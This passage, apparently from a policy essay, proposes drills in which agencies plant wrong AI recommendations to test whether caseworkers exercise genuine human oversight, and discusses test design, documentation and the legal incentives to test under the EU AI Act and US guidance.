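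An American agency could use a drill to show that its operators can interpret the AI's output and act on it, as M-25-21 requires. A drill would be better evidence than a quiz at the end of an online course. It could also test an agency's claim that an output is not the principal basis for its decisions. Suppose caseworkers who see no recommendation refuse 10 of 100 test files, while similar caseworkers who see a planted recommendation to refuse each file refuse 70. The agency could hardly claim that its staff form their own view. European and British regulators could use the same comparison to judge whether a person really takes part in a decision, since a high rate of agreement with an accurate system is not enough to tell.

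An inspector would have good reason to distrust a pass rate on its own, so the office should also be able to show who chose the errors, how many there were of each kind, how often staff rejected correct advice, which software version they used and what minimum the office had set beforehand. An outside body could approve the test files, as Britain does with its fictional threat images. Small offices could hire specialists, as some employers already do for phishing tests. An office that wants to alter the live system's output should agree this with the provider, because the change could depart from the instructions for use.

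If caseworkers missed most of the planted refusals, the office might have reason to believe that the system presents a risk, which would trigger its duty to suspend use. An office that never tests can more easily say that it did not know of the risk, which gives offices a reason not to test. The AI Act partly offsets this incentive by making negligence and precautions factors in setting fines. An office that found the weakness, stopped relying on the affected recommendations and tested again could use the drill in its defence, but the record would count against an office that filed the result and carried on.
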